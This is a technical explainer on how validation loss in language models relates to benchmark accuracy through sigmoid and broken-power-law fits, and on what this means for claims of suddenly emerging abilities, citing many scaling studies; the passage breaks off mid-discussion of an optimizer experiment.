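# Sigmoid fits from validation loss to benchmark accuracy in open language models, and what they say about sudden abilities

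## Loss, benchmark accuracy and the claim that abilities appear suddenly

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers judge these models mainly by their loss and their accuracy on benchmarks. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. On some benchmarks, model after model scores no better than guessing, and then the scores climb steeply. Many researchers relate the two measures with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's accuracy from its loss. Some fit one curve to open models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) from many developers. If such a curve holds, abilities that seem to appear suddenly may be an ordinary consequence of falling loss.

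### Loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the whole text, measured in nats.

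Take a text of four tokens, and suppose that a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 in turn. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, so the loss is 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would have a loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general formulas, where w_i is the i-th of n tokens and w_<i stands for all the tokens before it:

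L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(w_i | w_<i)

perplexity = exp(L)

A model can partly memorise its training text, so researchers usually report the validation loss, which is the same average on text kept out of training. The loss per token also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions per page, so losses per token aren't comparable between models with different vocabularies. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) avoided this problem by measuring 77 public checkpoints (saved states of models) on the same recent web text and dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens.

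### Accuracy and chance level

Loss is a quantity from information theory and does not directly describe performance on any real task, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore also test models on benchmarks. The most important benchmark for the early debate is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of questions it gets right.

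Random guessing would score 25%, which is the chance level. On a task where the model must write out its own answer, such as a sum, the chance level is close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all close to chance. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9%, well above the 34.5% scored by paid crowd workers without special training.

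### The power law for loss

Nothing like that step appears in the loss. The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable: nobody can be sure of the word after "my neighbour is called". The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets how large it is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. Subtract E and take logarithms of both sides, and the law becomes a straight line with slope −a, which is why scaling plots nearly always have logarithmic axes.

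*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) established the pattern with a formula that had no floor E and a compute exponent of about 0.05. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted the losses of over 400 models with E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a compute budget C is split between N and D to minimize loss, the N and D terms both shrink as the same power of C, which gives the simple formula again with a = αβ/(α+β).

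With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. This slow decline is part of what makes sudden abilities puzzling, since a benchmark score can rise from chance to a respectable level while the loss falls only a little.

The law is also less certain than its simple form suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slopes can differ between experimental regimes, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power-law shape unclear. The value of E is not known precisely either. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334.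 The value chosen changes the estimate of how much reducible loss a good model has left.

### What Wei and colleagues called emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the flat-then-steep pattern its name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they add that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. They present this second point as a consequence of the definition, but it is a further claim, because an ability that small models lack can still be predictable from something other than their scores, most obviously falling loss.

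Two authors manually sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced test suite. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving, and classed most of the others as tasks that no model could do or on which performance did not track scale. They conceded that deciding what counts as "near-random" performance involves some judgement.

One set of their plots shows MMLU accuracy against three measures: training compute, parameter count and perplexity. The perplexity version is an early form of the loss-to-accuracy curve. The plots cover two DeepMind model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, with four sizes of each. Every model with up to 7.1 billion parameters scores about 25%. The largest Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scores 67.5%, and the largest Gopher, with 280 billion, scores more than seven points lower.

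No models fall between those groups. The largest Gopher model used 43 times the compute of the next largest, and the largest Chinchilla model used 66 times the compute of the next largest. Accuracy rose above chance somewhere in that gap, but the plots don't show whether it jumped or climbed steadily. Wei and colleagues list 5·10^23 FLOP as the scale at which MMLU ability emerges in these families, but this is the compute of the first model above chance, so it is only an upper bound on any threshold. The flat part of the curve is also open to doubt, because *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beats chance on MMLU when scored on the text of the answers instead of their letters.

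Arithmetic is better evidence of a sharp rise. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until the 13-billion-parameter model, which used 2·10^22 FLOP of training compute. The next smaller model had used about half as much. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 10^23 FLOP, five times the compute at which GPT-3 improved. Some of that difference may come from the spacing of the model sizes, because the next smaller LaMDA model had used only a fifth as much compute.

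Compute predicts ability poorly in other cases too. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though they were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons. Loss is attractive as a horizontal axis here because it reflects some of the effect of better data and architecture, which compute does not. However, Wei and colleagues warn that differences in training data complicate comparisons of perplexity between model families.

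Accuracy that stays flat as compute grows can also mislead researchers. Given one worked example, GPT-3 failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem and proposed a different kind of model. PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance when trained with 2.5·10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

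### Three claims in the scaling-law account

According to the scaling-law account, abilities appear because loss falls predictably and accuracy is a fixed, smooth function of loss. Supporters and critics often mean different things by this account, so it helps to split it into three claims.

The descriptive claim is that one smooth curve fits the loss and the accuracy of the models that exist. The forecasting claim is that one can fit the curve on weak models and extend it to strong ones. The explanatory claim is that nothing sudden happens inside the model, so that a steep stretch in the scores comes from the way accuracy responds to loss. (The metric explanation is a close relative, and puts the jump down to how the answers are scored.)

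*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) grouped 16 benchmarks into six domains, such as knowledge and code generation, and fitted one sigmoid per domain to open models that included Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The average squared error was 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical miss of about four percentage points. The loss was measured on synthetic text written around the concepts that the benchmarks test, which helps the fit. The small error supports the sigmoid as a description of these models, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the scores used in the fit, including those of strong models, were already known.

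A sigmoid can pass close to all four of GPT-3's MMLU scores. Without the 175-billion-parameter model, though, the remaining scores are 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and a flat line fits them as well as any sigmoid that rises later, wherever the rise is. A sigmoid fitted to those three scores therefore could not have usefully predicted the fourth.

The same weakness can affect the step from compute to loss. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes their data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicts the other runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

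Forecasts sometimes succeed. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it used this fit to predict the model's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. This forecast excluded the 15 hardest problems and covered only those that even the small models sometimes solved, so the solve rates it was based on were all above zero. GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which scores had fallen as models grew, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

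A smooth loss is weaker evidence for the explanatory claim than it may seem. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, and that a smooth scaling law averages over many small jumps. Suppose that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most used skills first, and that the k-th skill matters in a share of text proportional to k^(−1.5). A model with the first n skills has reducible loss only on text that needs the others. The shares of those remaining skills add up to roughly a constant times n^(−0.5), which is a power law. Going from 100 skills to 101 lowers the reducible loss by half a percent, too little to notice on a plot, but raises accuracy on a benchmark that tests only skill 101 from chance to 100%.

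In this invented case, a steep enough sigmoid fits the relationship between loss and benchmark score well, so the descriptive claim is true. A forecast based on models with fewer than 101 skills fails because their scores don't indicate the later rise. The explanatory claim is false because the model did acquire something all at once.

Real networks show some signs of this, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) collects several. Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw induction heads, small circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form at the same time as a jump in the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the average. Such findings count against the claim that learning is gradual at every level of detail, but they do not show that the jumps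 on MMLU or in arithmetic have the same cause.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find that the field most often uses the definition of emergence by Wei and colleagues, but they prefer a stricter one from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). The stricter definition requires a compact internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour without reference to individual weights, so testing for emergence means looking inside the model. By that standard, an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and most of the 137 abilities that Berti and colleagues attribute to Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested.

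## How a sigmoid turns loss into a predicted accuracy

All three claims in the scaling-law account concern a function that takes a model's loss and returns its expected accuracy on a benchmark. A common choice is the bounded sigmoid:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(s(L − m)))

L is the model's loss, and g, m and s are constants for the benchmark. The floor g is the chance level, 0.25 for a test with four options. When the loss is far above m, the exponential is huge, so the fraction is almost zero and the accuracy stays close to g. When the loss is far below m, the exponential is almost zero and the accuracy approaches 1. The constant m is called the midpoint because at L = m the exponential equals 1 and the accuracy is halfway between g and 1, which is 0.625 on a four-option test.

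The steepness s determines how quickly accuracy rises as the loss falls. At the midpoint, the rate is s(1 − g)/4 per nat. With s = 15 and g = 0.25, that rate is 2.8, so lowering the loss by 0.01 nats adds 2.8 percentage points. The middle 80% of the rise from g to 1 requires the loss to fall by 4.4/s nats, or 0.29 nats here. Both m and s depend on the units of the loss, so constants fitted to nats per token don't apply to a loss in bits per byte.

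Sun and colleagues used this form for SuperValid, following *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), which weights each token's loss by the token's importance for an ability before adding up the losses. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also fits the floor and the ceiling, for a total of four constants instead of two.

### Fitting the curve

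A fit needs a loss and an accuracy for each of several models or training checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four durations each. Measuring them throughout training gave about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. They used the task loss, which is a model's cross-entropy on the correct answers of one benchmark, and divided it by the length of the answers in bytes. Researchers who fit open models from many developers often have only one pair per released model. But 1,400 checkpoints from 16 runs provide less information than 1,400 separate models would, because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike.

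Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so Bhagia and colleagues averaged loss and accuracy over a moving window of five checkpoints and discarded the first 10% of every run.

The simplest way to set the floor is to fix it at the chance level, as Sun and colleagues did. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates it by averaging the scores of ten small models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. This is sensible because a very weak model that favours short answers or common words may not score exactly 25%.

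The ceiling is harder to set. Even a perfect model can't reliably score 100% if the answer key has mistakes. Krajewski and colleagues point out that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and they offer a variant of their formula with a lower ceiling. Bhagia and colleagues let the data determine the ceiling, which can go wrong when the small models are all bad at a task. To steady the fit, they added an artificial data point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 1. This point is true by definition for a task loss, because a model with zero loss gives the right answer a probability of 1. The point would make less sense for the validation loss on ordinary text, which can't fall below the irreducible loss.

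A program then searches for the constants that minimise the average squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The problem isn't convex, so the search can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the fit as sensitive to initialisation, so it helps to start the search from several places and keep the best result.

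The last step is to check the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Sun and colleagues multiply the standard deviation of the residuals by 1.96 to get a 95% band, which for the SuperValid fits extends about 7.6 points on either side of the curve. Using the same width along the whole curve is somewhat misleading, because a small error in the loss changes the prediction much more on the steep part than on the flat parts. With s = 15, an error of 0.02 nats near the midpoint shifts the prediction by more than five points.

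The pattern of the residuals can be more informative than their size. If one developer's models all lie above the curve, loss alone does not determine accuracy, even if the average error is small. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, the relation between loss and accuracy varied so much with the training data that the researchers fitted a separate sigmoid for every combination of benchmark and dataset.

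### From compute to accuracy

A two-step forecast joins the sigmoid to the power law for loss. Compute goes into the power law, and the resulting loss goes into the sigmoid. Take an invented example in which a model family's loss follows

L = 1.7 + 0.9·(C/10^21)^(−0.15)

and a four-option benchmark has g = 0.25, m = 2.1 and s = 15.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
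| 10^21 | 2.60 | 25% |
| 10^22 | 2.34 | 27% |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 49% |
| 10^24 | 2.02 | 83% |
| 10^25 | 1.93 | 95% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a little less than the one before. The loss continues this pattern between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, yet accuracy rises from 27% to 83%. Neither formula has a break or a jump. Accuracy climbs steeply in that range because the loss passes 2.1 there.

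Someone with only the two smallest models would see scores of 25% and 27%. On a 1,000-question benchmark, the standard error of such a score is about 1.4 points, so they couldn't be confident that the second model was better than chance. They might well call the later rise emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

The rise in accuracy is symmetric in loss but not in compute. Going from 10% of the way up to halfway takes 8 times as much compute, and going from halfway to 90% multiplies compute by another 21, because each equal drop in loss requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. On a plot with a logarithmic compute axis, the curve therefore leaves the floor more abruptly than it approaches the ceiling.

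The example also shows what is at stake in the choice of ceiling. Suppose that the benchmark's true ceiling were 60% and its midpoint 2.15. The two smallest models would still score 25% and 27%, but the largest would score 59% instead of 95%. Far above the midpoint, a sigmoid with ceiling c is almost exactly

g + (c − g)·exp(s·m)·exp(−s·L)

Weak models' scores can therefore determine s and the product (c − g)·exp(s·m), but not c and m separately. Fixing the ceiling c at 1 removes the ambiguity, but that assumption can't be tested with the weak models' scores.

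### Why the curve is S-shaped

The curve is S-shaped partly because scores are bounded. An average score can't stay far below chance unless a model is systematically wrong, and it can't exceed 100%, so a curve that runs from chance to 100% has to flatten at both ends. Bhagia and colleagues justify their sigmoid this way, but the same reasoning supports other S-shaped curves, such as the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. That curve and the sigmoid are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ in the tails, where a forecaster with only weak models gets all of their data.

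Multiple-choice scoring can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. The model's answer is the option it considers most probable, so the result depends on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Suppose a weak model assigns a probability of 2% to the right answer and 3% to the most likely wrong one. A better model assigns them 4% and 5%, and an even better one assigns them 6% and 5%. The loss on the right answer falls steadily, from 3.9 to 3.2 to 2.8 nats, but only the last model answers correctly.

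With two options, the right answer's share of their combined probability is exactly 1/(1 + exp(−margin)), a sigmoid in the margin, where the margin is the right answer's log-probability minus the wrong answer's. If the margin grew linearly as the loss fell, the share would also be a sigmoid in the loss.

Real margins are less regular than that. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, that share fell to about 40%. The probabilities of the wrong answers also change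 as models grow, but not in step with that of the right answer. A sigmoid fitted to the task loss ignores these changes, so it relies on them averaging out over many questions.

**Averaging over questions.** An S-shape can also arise when no single question improves gradually. Suppose that question i has its own threshold t_i, and that every model with a loss below t_i gets it right. A model with a higher loss guesses, and is right with probability g. Let F(L) be the share of questions whose threshold is at or below L. A model with loss L then knows the answers to a share 1 − F(L) of the questions and guesses the rest:

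accuracy = (1 − F(L)) + g·F(L) = g + (1 − g)(1 − F(L))

F is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, so as the loss L falls, the average accuracy rises with 1 − F(L), the share of thresholds above L. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution with centre m and scale 1/s, then 1 − F(L) equals 1/(1 + exp(s(L − m))), which gives exactly the bounded sigmoid. Then m is the median threshold, and the standard deviation of the thresholds is 1.81/s, or 0.12 nats in the compute example.

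Suppose a benchmark has ten questions on which guessing never works, and a model answers each one correctly once its loss falls below that question's threshold. The thresholds are 2.30, 2.22, 2.17, 2.13, 2.11, 2.09, 2.07, 2.03, 1.98 and 1.90. A model with a loss of 2.25 answers one question correctly, and the number rises to three at 2.15, seven at 2.05 and nine at 1.95. The score therefore goes through 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, even though each question switches from wrong to right at a single loss. With thousands of questions, the steps would be too small to see.

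The slope of the curve at a given loss is proportional to the density of thresholds there, so it depends partly on which questions the benchmark's makers chose. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a distribution of question difficulties and estimate these difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For ten of them, spreading the questions evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range. They also prove that if an improvement falls entirely within a gap between question difficulties, the benchmark can fail to detect it no matter how many times the test is repeated. Some steep rises in accuracy may therefore reflect a cluster of questions of similar difficulty, and some plateaus may reflect a gap.

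A smooth average does not show whether single abilities arrive smoothly or suddenly. Truong and colleagues write benchmark accuracy as an average of many sigmoids, one per question, each with its own difficulty and sharpness. Their horizontal axis is an estimated ability that rises with the logarithm of compute, but the same reasoning applies to loss. The same average curve, with a steepness of 15 for example, could come from questions whose accuracy jumps instantly at thresholds spread over a range of losses, from questions that all share one midpoint and improve gradually, or from a mixture.

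Data on single questions are needed to tell these cases apart. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) put each question 20 times to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If every question had a single threshold, a higher-ranked model would never do worse on it than a lower-ranked one, apart from sampling noise. They flagged the questions that broke this rule by more than noise would normally explain. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, they flagged 9% and 8% of the questions, not far above the 5% that their test could flag by mistake. They flagged 32% on MMLU and 56% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

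The single-threshold picture is therefore a rough approximation for mathematics and a poor one for GPQA. Mixing models from different developers can make the approximation worse. On GSM8K, the share of flagged items rose to 28% when the researchers used Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models instead of Qwen3. Hu, Liang and colleagues inspected flagged items and found that some of the reversals come from faulty questions or scoring rules.

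### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible curve:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance such as an error rate, x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or training data, and the product runs over n breaks. With no breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a limit a. On logarithmic axes, a plot of y − a against x is a series of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends, one at each break. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets the slope of its first segment. Break i lies at dᵢ and changes the slope by cᵢ, and a small fᵢ makes the bend sharp. For a benchmark on which small models guess, c₀ is zero and the first segment is flat.

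The bounded sigmoid is a special case of this formula. Let y be the error rate and let x = exp(−L), which grows as the loss falls. With one break and a = 0, b = 1 − g, c₀ = 0 and c₁·f₁ = 1, the formula reduces to the sigmoid with s = 1/f₁ and m = −ln d₁. In a sigmoid, the constant s sets both how fast the score leaves the floor and how fast it nears the ceiling. A broken law has a separate constant for each, 1/f₁ for the departure and c₁ for the approach. Having separate constants matters if early progress on a benchmark poorly predicts how quickly models master the last questions.

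This flexibility requires more constants. A broken law with one break has six, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues find starting values with a grid search, then refine them by least squares on the logarithm of the scores. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the results for the largest few models or datasets and keeping the number that best predicts those results.

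In *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, Caballero objects that sigmoids do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately, and recommends a broken law instead. The 2022 paper only partly supports him. The broken law extrapolated best on 15 of 20 language tasks, compared with three kinds of power law and a formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022). That formula, which includes an S-curve in the logarithm of x as a special case, did not come first on any of the tasks.

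However, x in these tests was the amount of training data, so none of them included a sigmoid from loss to accuracy. Half of the tasks measured a loss instead of a benchmark score, and the benchmark scores all came from one model size, 262 million parameters. In a separate test on image classification, the broken law extrapolated well from performance on the pretraining task to accuracy on a new task, but Caballero and colleagues did not compare it with a sigmoid there.

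In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid and a broken law from validation loss to accuracy, using training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then tested both on new runs, a new training dataset and other model families. They supplied the true loss each time, so errors in predicting the loss could not affect the results. The sigmoid had the smaller error on six of ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and the broken law on the other four. The average error was 3.6 points for the sigmoid and 3.5 for the broken law. The broken law did clearly better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (2.9 points against 4.0), and clearly worse on ARC Easy (6.5 against 5.0).

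These results are evidence against Caballero's objection as a general rule about loss-to-accuracy curves. The objection may still hold for long-range forecasts, because many of the test models were no larger than those used for the fit.

A broken law also can't predict a sharp bend from data well before it. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on four-digit addition, where the curve bends at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included networks trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit needed points from 415 examples or more.

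Other researchers have tried simpler curves: Gadre and colleagues (2024) use an exponential, and Krajewski and colleagues model the logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute. Caballero has gone the other way. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken law to several inputs at once, such as parameters, data and training steps, and add an explicit limit for the error of random guessing. In its simplest case, the new formula is a power law b·x^(−c) combined with a limit a:

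y = 1 / (x^c/b + 1/a) = a / (1 + (a/b)·x^c)

This is a sigmoid in the logarithm of x, so Caballero's own formulas contain sigmoids. The disagreement is over whether so few constants are enough.

Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts later accuracies from the scores during the first 20% of a training run and the model's losses on 256,000 individual tokens. Its error on the ten benchmarks averaged 1.8 points, about half that of the sigmoid. A version given the earlier scores but no losses averaged 2.1 points, so most of the advantage seems to come from the earlier scores. The sigmoid and the broken law were not given those scores. Their errors on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, two model families unlike those used for the fit, were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, even with the true loss supplied.

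## Whether models with the same loss score the same

A loss-to-accuracy curve gives one accuracy for each loss, so it works only if models with the same loss get the same score. The large errors on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid are a reason to doubt that they do, because Hu, Pan and colleagues had supplied the true loss for both families. Researchers get better evidence from controlled experiments, where they train models that differ in one respect, such as data or size, and check whether the relation between loss and performance changes.

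### Putting losses on one scale

Developers usually report loss per token, on text held out from their own training data. Such figures differ both in the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and in the text. Dividing the total loss by bytes, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did, solves the tokenizer problem. If a text of B bytes splits into T tokens and the model's loss is L nats per token, then

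bits per byte = L·T / (B·ln 2)

L·T is the total loss on the text, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 2.0 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 2.4. The second model has a higher loss per token, but its total loss is 480 nats against 500, so it predicts the passage better, at 0.69 bits per byte against 0.72. Some researchers divide by characters instead. For English that makes almost no difference, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

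No conversion solves the other problem. Researchers can measure every model on the same text, but any text resembles some models' training data more than others'. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained the same 417-million-parameter Llama model on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (a cleaned web crawl) and a version of the Pile (a mixture that includes academic papers and code). These were the losses after about 8 billion tokens, with the last column averaging the task loss over five benchmarks:

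| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 4.78 |

The model trained on the Pile has by far the lowest loss on the Pile, but it predicts benchmark answers worse than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. Loss on FineWeb-Edu ranks the best model first, but it isn't neutral either. The C4 and Pile models have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, yet the C4 model has the lower task loss on HellaSwag (2.95 against 3.26) and the Pile model has the lower task loss on MMLU (4.46 against 5.33). A curve that predicts benchmark results from loss on FineWeb-Edu has to give these two models nearly the same result on each benchmark.

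### Which choices move the curve

To find out what else matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected over 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own runs and some from public models. For each training setup they related the loss on ordinary text to the task loss with a shifted power law:

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text is the lowest loss that a model trained on that dataset could reach on the text, E_task is the lowest it could reach on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one factor, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

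Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Model size made almost no difference, as Du and colleagues had already found for GPT-style models. A bigger model just gets further along the same curve. Context length, learning rate and learning rate schedule also made almost no difference, and increasing the tokenizer's vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 128,000 had only a minor effect.

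Architecture also mattered little. This is more surprising, because the comparison included Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. The researchers compared Mamba and Llama models of similar size, at about 370 million and 420 million parameters. With C4 or the Pile as training data, the average task losses of the two designs were within 0.1 of each other. With FineWeb-Edu, the gap was 0.18 at the smaller size and 0.16 at the larger, even though the two designs had equal losses on FineWeb-Edu text at each size. These two gaps are small compared with the 0.74 between the best and worst training datasets in the table.

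Some public models deviated from the expected curve even though their data and architecture matched. These models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it.

All of these results concern the task loss. Accuracy is less directly tied to validation loss because it also depends on how the model scores the wrong options. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet its task loss there followed the power law as well as it did on other benchmarks.

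Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked at accuracy directly. Under what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, models pretrained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or training settings. This can hold even if no one knows in advance what those capabilities will be. In their experiments, the relation between loss and accuracy varied greatly from task to task, and accuracy didn't always rise steadily as loss fell, but for each task the models fell along a single, sometimes noisy, curve.

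In one test, they compared transformers that normalise their internal signals before each main computation with transformers that do so after. They trained hundreds of models with 4 million to 134 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with randomly chosen training settings, and measured loss in bits per character. On the tasks they plotted, such as ARC Easy, both kinds followed a common trend. A developer who holds the data fixed can then choose between designs by loss alone, without running benchmarks on large models.

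The evidence is strongest for easy tasks. Lourie and colleagues needed tasks on which tiny models already show some progress, because two models that are both guessing will score about the same however different they are. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, far fewer than the GPT-3 versions that scored at chance on MMLU. They also acknowledge that changing the data breaks the correspondence between loss and score, so their results don't support fitting one curve to models from many developers.

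### Equal loss, different results

Even models trained on the same data to the same loss sometimes score differently. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) reported early examples in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from random grammars, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models until they came very close to it. The models filled in a missing word in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. To test what the models had learned, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

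On one grammar the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A normally trained model with 235 million parameters reached 3.204, and the classifier got 49.2% right. A model of the same size, trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206, but the classifier got only 42.3% right. Liu and colleagues also gave the classifier the true word probabilities as input. This "lookup table" has the lowest possible loss by construction, but the classifier scored 39.7%. As models grew beyond 9 million parameters, the loss barely changed, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

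Liu and colleagues explain the difference in terms of flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Among models with equal loss, the flatter ones did better. Their proof shows that ordinary training keeps moving towards flatter solutions after the loss has stopped falling, which would explain why longer training kept helping.

This is weaker evidence against a loss-to-accuracy curve than it looks. Models at the lowest possible loss on a kind of text all make the same predictions about it, so they would give the same answers to questions drawn from it. The differences appeared because the classifier used the models' internal activations rather than their predictions. Liu and colleagues also found the effect clearest near the lowest possible loss, and real models are far from it.

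*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more direct counterexample. It compares two models with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same real text with the same settings except for the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. One used AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the other used AdamW with an addition also called Nexus. In ordinary training, the optimizer averages the gradients from several small batches (the directions in which each batch would change the weights) and then takes one step. Nexus takes a small trial step after each batch and passes the total movement to AdamW. This favours weights at which the gradients from different sources of text, such as code and mathematics, point in similar directions.

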